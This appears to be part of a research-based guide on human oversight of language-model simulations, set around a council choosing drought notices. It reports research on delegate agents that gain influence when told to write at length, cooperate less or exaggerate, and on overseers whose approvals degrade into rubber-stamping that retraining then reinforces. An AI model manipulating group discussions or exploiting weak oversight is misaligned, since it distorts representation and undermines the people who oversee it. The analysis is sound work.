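In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) describe a useful check in which the modeller adds a vaccine that has no effect. If the results change anyway, the random numbers no longer match between the runs. The town's modeller could schedule a text that reaches nobody and see whether the number of litres stays the same.

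Both studies concern models with written rules. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that having two language models choose their words using the same random numbers can cut the samples needed to compare them by up to 75%. But they tested this on standard questions in knowledge, mathematics and programming, where one answer doesn't affect the next question. In the town, the denial changes Mr Hale's prompt and his reply changes his neighbour's prompt, so the two towns diverge even with perfectly matched random numbers. On commercial services, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a model's answer can also depend on which other customers' requests the server processes with it, and a seed doesn't control that.

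The modeller should therefore run a few pairs and measure the correlation before assuming that pairing will reduce the number of runs needed. Like extra runs, pairing can't correct a mistake that both towns share. It also doesn't reduce the number of people needed to test whether steering improves decisions, because an official who explores 1,000 runs still counts as one participant.

### Comparing experts with and without the controls

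Running the simulation many times can show what an edit does, but testing whether being able to edit improves people's decisions requires comparing groups of people. A fair test needs four groups, all working on the same cases.

| Group | What it works with |
|---|---|
| Experts alone | Maps, records and the wording of both notices |
| Simulation alone | Untouched runs; a rule fixed in advance picks the option with the best average |
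| Experts with a fixed report | The same documents, plus a report on the untouched runs |
| Experts able to steer | The same documents and report, plus the controls |

Comparing experts who have a report with experts alone shows how much the simulation's information helps. Comparing experts who steer the simulation with experts who have a fixed report shows what the controls add, and the organisers should name this as the main comparison before they start. The experts-alone group helps keep the organisers from crediting the simulation with things the experts already knew, and the simulation-alone group lets them notice if the experts are making its recommendations worse.

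All three groups of experts need equal time and equal encouragement to look for problems. Otherwise the steering group may do better only because its members spent an extra hour thinking about ramps.

#### Planting known errors

Nobody knows the right action for an invented person like Mr Hale, so in an ordinary run nobody can count how many of his actions are wrong. The organisers can instead plant errors that they can check, such as a text that reaches someone without a phone or a gate that lets through twice as many people as it should. They then count how many planted errors the experts fix and how many correct details the experts wrongly change.

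Suppose the engineer reviews 100 records, of which 20 contain a planted error. She fixes 16 of those and spoils 4 of the 80 sound ones, a net gain of 12 correct records. That gain depends on how many errors the organisers chose to plant. If only 5% of records are wrong in normal use, the same rates would give 40 fixes and about 48 new errors per 1,000 records. The spoiling rate is also very uncertain, since 4 out of 80 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 12%. When errors are rare, the test needs several hundred sound records to show whether she fixes more errors than she adds.

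The order of the cases also matters. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in tasks that came straight after one with an obvious failure. When a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but one obvious error may make people more alert for a short time. The organisers should therefore shuffle the cases and include some runs with no planted errors.

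#### Scoring the decisions blind

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for scoring. Five specialists rated every treatment a physician could choose in each case before participants were recruited, so the ratings couldn't depend on who chose a treatment or what advice they had seen. For the town, a panel could rate each option (texts, paper, both or neither) for a dozen past droughts elsewhere, with the names and details changed in case the language model has read about those droughts. If the experts write free-form plans instead, an assistant should put all the plans into the same format and remove any mention of the simulation before the panel sees them.

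Scoring with a language model would be cheaper but could give different results from human scoring. Chen and colleagues found that their model judge rated 50% of decisions potentially harmful, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. The clinicians also often disagreed with each other, so the organisers need several scorers and a rule for settling disputes.

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between groups takes about 63 experts per group, or 189 across the three groups that include people, if each expert makes one decision. Giving each expert several cases reduces that number, although six decisions by one person provide less information than six by different people. A council with five officers can't run this test alone, but it could join with other councils that use the same simulation, or use planted errors to learn something about its own reviewers.

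### What controlled studies have found

As of December 2026, no published controlled study appears to have compared people who steer a language-model simulation with people who only read its results or have no simulation. The closest evidence comes from people using AI for other tasks, and it gives no reason to assume that adding a person helps.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them before generative AI was common. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

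Whether people and the AI did better together than either did alone depended heavily on which was better at the task. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

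Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results because most studies never tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies also differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

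Feedback may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the earlier experiments and found somewhat better results in those where people learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. This is discouraging for policy simulations, because their users see many explanations from agents but rarely learn what would have happened under the option they rejected.

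People and AI can also contribute without one correcting the other. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and AI made different errors. The council could apply this by asking officers to forecast the savings before they see the simulation, then averaging their forecasts with the simulated one. This takes much less work than steering, so it would be useful to include in the test as an alternative.

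The sepsis experiment shows that the apparent benefit of combining human and AI judgement depends heavily on the comparison. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 physicians difficult cases on which the AI's advice was often poor. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. Physicians without any advice chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions, which was not significantly different from 56.3%. Physicians who saw the recommendation clearly did better than the AI would have done alone, but it is much less clear that its advice helped them.

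In the closest test of a simulation's effect on decisions, language models made the decisions instead of people. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, collected 50 real product and policy changes and had the models choose whether to release each one, revise it, delay it, limit it to some users or release it with safeguards. They compared the models' choices with and without a report of how a simulated public had reacted. The report helped weaker models most, raising the weakest model's score by 20 percentage points, and added little for models that already did well.

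A choice counted as right if it matched what eventually happened to the change, even if another outcome would have been better. The wording of the task mattered more than the simulation. Explaining the five options more clearly in the prompt raised the scores of the three leading commercial models by 24 to 34 points. If one group in the council's test got a clearer explanation of its options than another, the difference in wording alone could outweigh any benefit of steering.

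## Keeping the decision with people

A simulation that passed such a test could still displace people from decisions that belong to them. Displacement occurs when a simulation's output replaces a human decision, or a person's own say, that it was only meant to inform. In the town, simulated residents might replace the real ones, so that nobody asks the retired nurse how she would like to hear about the drought. The results might also replace the judgement of the officer who has to choose, so that she approves whichever notice saved more water in the simulation.

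A council can avoid one of these mistakes and still make the other. An officer may weigh the simulation's results carefully without having spoken to any residents. A council may also survey every household and then choose whichever option the program ranks highest.

### How simulated residents replace real ones

Public consultation can disappear without anyone proposing to abolish it. In the town, it might take four droughts.

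During the first, the council surveys 400 residents and uses the simulation only for questions the survey left out. *A replica for our democracies* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to use simulation, since real trials of ways to organise public deliberation can be expensive, raise ethical problems or be too small to give clear answers. The paper considers how digital twins could help.

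In the second drought, the simulated answers come within a few points of the survey, so the council saves money by interviewing only 100 people. The survey's margin of error grows from about 5 points to 10, which makes it less likely to reveal errors in the simulation. By the third drought it hasn't revealed any, so the council drops it. The council has also reopened the library by then. The real nurse may have forgiven the council, but her persona still has the grudge, and no new survey answer will correct it. In the fourth drought, a man complains at a public meeting that texts don't reach the older people in his street. An officer replies that the council has already consulted 1,000 residents, though all of them were simulated.

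Every cut looked reasonable at the time, but digital twins are not accurate enough to justify these cuts. More accurate twins would make the cuts more tempting without giving the man at the meeting a chance to be heard.

The council may then repeat the simulated opinions to the residents. Karpas (2026) interviewed Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. She worries about leaders who learn from AI what the public thinks and then reflect it back to the public. If the council announces that most residents are happy with texts, people who aren't may conclude that they are alone and keep quiet. Stromer-Galley accepts that focus groups also gave campaigns an imperfect picture, but the real people in them could at least surprise the campaign.

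Claudio Novelli, who works at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, described to Karpas a set of rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. Parties shouldn't use them to learn how people make sense of politics. They may use them to test a message, depending on how risky the decision is and how closely the simulated voters match real ones. For example, a party could use them to brainstorm in an internal meeting, but not to decide whether to join an alliance. Novelli also points out that the outliers language models tend to miss are often the people who change others' minds.

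These proposed rules would have put a sensible limit on the town's use of simulation. The council could still have tested wordings on simulated residents, but it would have had to ask real residents before restricting anyone's water.

### Agents that speak for a person

Somebody else wrote the nurse's persona, whereas in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an agent interviews the person it will represent. The agent then argues for that person in a discussion with other people's agents, while another language model drafts a policy and revises it after each round. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind.

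The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents acting on behalf of simulated people discussed rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity because the agents already agreed. The simulated advisers in the Taiwan wargame also hardly ever argued. The researchers therefore switched the topic to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another.

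In the main experiment, 746 American adults went through three processes in random order. In one, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent spoke for them. In the third, an AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone, also drawing on mock interviews with four simulated people.

Most participants preferred taking part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they took part, 6.9 when an agent did and 6.1 with the single AI. The table shows by how many standard deviations each of the other processes outperformed the single AI, and what share of the difference the agents recovered.

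| Measure | Agent speaks | Person speaks | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Direct comparison of the three processes | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the discussion | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

Anthis and colleagues report the 68% and 82% figures. The two lower figures follow from their other results and suggest that "agents recover about two-thirds of the satisfaction" is a generous summary. The difference in fairness between speaking and sending an agent was not statistically significant.

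All of these percentages describe how people felt, not how accurately the agents represented their opinions or how fair the budgets were. The experiment also had no public meeting for comparison, since the people who spoke for themselves were talking to AI agents. When asked to compare sending an agent with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly, but they hadn't tried such a discussion in the study.

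#### Getting more influence by typing the right instruction

In another experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people and varied what each person told their agent. They measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one the person wanted:

$$S = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |p_k - g_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the percentage the person wanted for priority $k$, and $g_k$ is the percentage it got. Suppose someone wants to give 40% of a privacy budget to consent, 30% to limits on government surveillance, 20% to collecting less data, and 10% to ownership of personal data. If the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20 and the score is 90. Someone with middling opinions will score well without influencing anybody, but the researchers assigned the instructions at random, so this can't explain the differences in scores between instructions.

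Agents had more influence when their people told them to write at length, to cooperate less or to state the numbers they wanted. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later in the round had more influence too. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 got more for their people than those running on the four other models, and agents running on Mistral Large got less. Telling an agent to rely on logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference.

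Two residents with the same opinion could therefore get different results because one of them knew what to type or had a better model. Ordinary meetings also favour confident people with time to talk, and the researchers reduced this advantage by giving every agent one message per round and hiding identities behind aliases. But everyone at a public meeting can see when someone talks for twenty minutes, and the chair can stop them, while a private instruction to an agent is much harder to notice. Among the participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

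### Discussions that people can't join

Anthis and colleagues see their agents as a way to amplify human input rather than replace it. Nobody has time to attend every discussion that affects them, some topics require training, and some decisions depend on information that companies and governments can't share. An agent could take part in all of these cases, and it would then be fair to compare having an agent take part with having no say at all.

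Low and Duys make a similar case in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. They built Habermolt, a public website where each person's agent interviews them, joins discussions on their behalf and helps produce a statement the group can agree on. Citizens' assemblies are expensive and have room for only a few dozen people, so almost no one takes part in them anyway.

Lack of time is the strongest argument for having an agent speak for someone. If the nurse has clear views on water and no free evenings, an agent that repeats those views accurately gives her representation she would otherwise lack. The argument is weaker for technical topics. Someone who would need a week's training to form an opinion has none yet to give the agent in an interview, so the agent has to fill the gap with a reasonable-sounding one from its language model.

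Secret information raises a harder problem, because the organiser can't let the person read the discussion, so she can't tell whether the agent misrepresented her. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment involved neither advanced technical topics nor secret information, so the 68% and 82% don't apply to the situations where they think agents would be most useful.

Low and Duys came to see correction as the most important part of their system. Their website lets people return and edit what their agent said, then recalculates the group's statement. Getting people to come back turned out to be at least as hard as representing them accurately or combining their views. Low and Duys even tried having the website email people the position they were most likely to disagree with. They warn that without corrections, an agent comes to reflect the company that built its language model,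 and the process only looks participatory.

The interview can also shape the opinion it collects. Low and Duys give the example of a parent thinking about a social media ban for under-15s. Asking about children's mental health pushes the parent towards a ban, while asking whether the state should decide what teenagers do online pushes them against it. Survey designers know this problem well, but all their respondents see the same wording, which other people can inspect, whereas an agent may word its questions differently for each person.

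### Accuracy, consent and authority

Even if an agent could predict every answer the nurse would give, she wouldn't have agreed to let it speak for her, so it would have no right to commit her to anything. In the same way, a sister who always knows how the nurse will vote may not fill in her ballot. Low and Duys accept this point about their own system, writing that learning someone's preferences is far from holding a mandate to act for them.

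Consent is fairly easy to obtain from real people, because the council can ask them. Anthis and colleagues' participants all agreed to take part. The modeller invented the town's personas, so there may be no individual whose permission is missing. But if the council claims on the basis of these personas that it has heard from older residents, the claim is false, however realistic the personas are.

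How much authority participants have depends on what the organiser must do with the result. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises proposals for public consultations whose results OpenAI would be free to reject. On this view, real democracy is a struggle over power and resources, and better ways to collect opinions don't give anyone more power. Many ordinary consultations aren't binding either, but residents whom the council ignores can complain to a newspaper, organise their neighbours or vote against the councillors, which simulated residents won't do.

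Fenwick McKelvey's book *SimPolitics* (2026) gives the history behind these doubts, tracing American efforts to represent voters "in computer systems, through computer systems, and as computer systems". The town could easily go through the same sequence, from a list of residents, to a poll by text message, to a persona that answers the poll. McKelvey argues that as these American efforts progressed, people lost sight of the difference between a computer system and a political system.

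The book also gives reasons to doubt the promises. In the early 1960s, a firm called the Simulmatics Corporation offered to simulate politics by computer. Simulmatics was only a footnote in a 1972 book McKelvey came across about computers in campaigns, which was mostly about databases and direct mail. McKelvey wants readers to ask how the latest AI differs from the last thing people called AI. One difference is that a program from the 1960s couldn't interview anyone. The history, which ends in the late 1980s, can't show that today's agents will fail. But McKelvey's point about confusing the two systems doesn't depend on the agents failing, and it becomes more important if they work.

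Another objection would apply even if the agents were perfectly accurate and had full consent and binding authority. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* argues that taking part in politics makes people better citizens, and that AI projects for democracy mostly treat them as sources of preferences. Its example is the jury. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who studied American democracy in the 1830s, thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but valued them because they taught people to take responsibility.

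The essay offers no measurements, and its argument is weak against replacing a two-question survey, because people learn little from answering one. The argument is stronger for meetings and assemblies. A resident who spends an evening with the water engineer learns why the pressure drops at night, and may have to defend the leaflet to a neighbour the next day. Anthis and colleagues found weak evidence of this effect. People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part in a discussion and by 13.9 after sending an agent. The difference is small, and a change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement.

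### How results replace the official's judgement

The officer is also likely to give up her role gradually. In the first year, she reads the records of past droughts, rings the water engineer, decides on leaflets and then checks her decision against the simulation. The next year she is busy and opens the simulation results first. People are more likely to agree with an AI's answer when they see it before forming their own, which psychologists call anchoring.

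Then she notices that her colleagues ask for reasons only when she departs from the results. If a notice fails after she overrules the simulation, she is responsible, but she can blame the simulation if she followed it. After a few years she stops ringing the engineer, because nothing the engineer knows would change what she does. She is still formally responsible for the decision, but the simulation is the only evidence she has consulted.

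The design of the simulation can speed this up. Someone who types in a policy and gets back a story is consuming answers instead of exploring, as Chen describes, and a detailed story can create the "mirage of knowledge" that RAND's wargamers fear. In *A Government of Agents*, Halpern (2026) sees a similar tendency on a much larger scale in AI platforms for pandemics, logistics and military operations that treat politics as automated bureaucracy.

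Automation bias can affect an officer who still has all her skills, but over a longer period she can also lose them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more an automatic system can do, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Suppose the simulation picks a good notice in each of nine ordinary dry summers. In the tenth, the treatment works break down and the tap water is unsafe, a situation unlike anything in the simulation. The officer, who hasn't chosen a notice without the simulation for nine years, has until the evening to decide how to tell everyone.

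### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that Bainbridge's irony now applies to people who supervise AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them and keep asking for approval, so people tire and start approving without looking closely. They rely on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. They also practise the underlying work less, and gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

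They add that the damage may compound. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their agents. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more output like that, and the next overseer will find it even harder to stay alert. This could also happen in simulations when people's ratings of the agents' behaviour are used to retrain the agents.

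Mitchell and colleagues only review other people's research. They say studies of prolonged AI use have found weaker skills, less critical thinking and less vigilance. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding is the least useful here, because people whose brains do less while a model helps them write may still think just as well afterward.

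Most of this evidence comes from uses of AI other than simulation, including programming, writing and conversations with chatbots. A programmer may approve an agent's actions dozens of times a day, whereas the officer might open the drought simulation twice a year. She is unlikely to get approval fatigue, although the modeller who reads transcripts all week might. Loss of skill could be a bigger problem for her than for the programmer because droughts are rare, so each decision she hands over is a large part of her practice.

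Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. This reply works well for agents but less well for simulations, whose results are more like a page of search results. The officer can spend a week reviewing them, and nothing happens until she acts.

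Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records help, but reject the objection that these will solve the problem. They say that people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a system more because it offers them, even when the explanations are wrong. A better interface also can't fix an organisation that gives people too much to review. These limits apply fully to simulations, whose agents can keep producing explanations for as long as people ask for them.

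The last objection is that improvements in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the approvals of worn-out reviewers could make matters worse. A simpler answer for the town is that if texts save more water but leave out people without phones, somebody has to decide how much that matters, even with a perfectly reliable forecast of the litres saved.

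### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

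These duties cover only high-risk systems. Broadly, that means AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, border control and safety in the water supply, or AI built into products that already need safety checks. A program that controls the pressure in the town's pipes might qualify, but a simulation that helps officers choose between texts and leaflets probably wouldn't.

The duties don't apply yet, either. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

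A council could still use Article 14 as a checklist, but the list would be incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do, but include little about whether they realistically can. An overseer can also be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. And the power to override a simulation adds little, because the officer was always free to ignore it. To use that freedom well, she needs her own opinion, based on something besides the simulation.

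### A procedure for the water notice

The steps below are meant for decisions that are hard to undo or that affect some residents much more than others. They would not be worth the time for minor decisions, such as the colour of a leaflet.

1. **Record a judgement before seeing the results.** The officer writes down which notice she would choose, how many litres she expects it to save and what would change her mind. She can do this in ten minutes. Besides protecting her from anchoring, it makes her forecast more useful. If her forecast and the simulation's are equally accurate, with an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the average of the two has a variance of

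$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Suppose each forecast is typically wrong by 3,000 litres. If she forecasts independently and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the average of the two is typically wrong by about 2,320 litres. If she has seen the results and the correlation is 0.9, the average is typically wrong by about 2,920 litres, so asking her improves the forecast very little.

2. **Show the spread of runs.** "Paper saves 2,000 litres more" sounds settled, but with the same 3,000-litre variation as before, a paper run beats a text run only about 68% of the time. The officer should see this figure, or a chart with a dot for every run, next to the average, with a reminder that the real town may differ from every run.

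3. **Ask the people affected.** The council needs a large survey to estimate a percentage, but not to discover a problem. If one household in ten has some difficulty with texts, and people mention it when asked, ringing 20 households at random gives an 88% chance of hearing about it. Ringing 30 raises that to 96%. Officers should ring landlines and knock on doors too, because people without mobile phones are the likeliest to have been left out. They should also read the relevant personas to a few of the people these are supposed to resemble. Low and Duys's experience suggests that hardly anyone will visit a website to correct them.

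4. **Name who decides, and why.** One person signs the decision and gives reasons that would make sense to someone who had never heard of the simulation. The officer might write: "Leaflets to every house, with texts as a reminder. I preferred leaflets before I saw the runs, and the runs were too close to change my mind. Two of the people we rang have poor eyesight, so we are using large print." Residents can argue with those reasons. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody who benefits from approving an output should oversee it, so the company that sold the council its simulation shouldn't write the recommendation.

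5. **Practise without the simulation.** Once a year, the officers work through a past or invented drought with only maps, records and a telephone. A past drought is better, because they can compare their choices with what happened. At least one exercise should involve something the simulation has never represented, such as contaminated water. New staff should do several before they first see the simulation.

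The records from the first step can also reveal when the officer has stopped deciding. Suppose her first choice differed from the simulation's in four of ten decisions, and she switched to the simulation's choice each time. She may have been right to switch, and the meter readings may eventually help show whether she was, but the council should ask her about it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest other signs, such as reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, and reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that managers could misuse such monitoring to judge employees' performance, which is a good reason to let the officers keep these records themselves.

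No published study appears to have tested this whole procedure with a language-model simulation. The evidence for its parts varies.

| Step | What researchers have studied | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement first | Recording a view before seeing AI advice, as a way to reduce anchoring | Whether it improves decisions made with simulations |
| Show the spread | The statistics are standard | Whether officials decide better when they see it |
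| Ask the people affected | People were more satisfied when they took part than when an agent did | Whether asking them leads to a better notice |
| Name who decides, and why | Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier work about overseers' roles and incentives | Whether a signed reason reduces deference to a simulation |
| Practise without it | Studies of other AI tools report loss of skill | How much practice an official needs to keep the skill |

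Officers may dislike the procedure. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. Under pressure, an office will drop whichever step seems slowest, which will usually be the telephone calls. The calls should be dropped last, because the other steps help the officer use what she and the modeller already know, but only a resident can tell her, for example, that the whole street throws away council leaflets unread.
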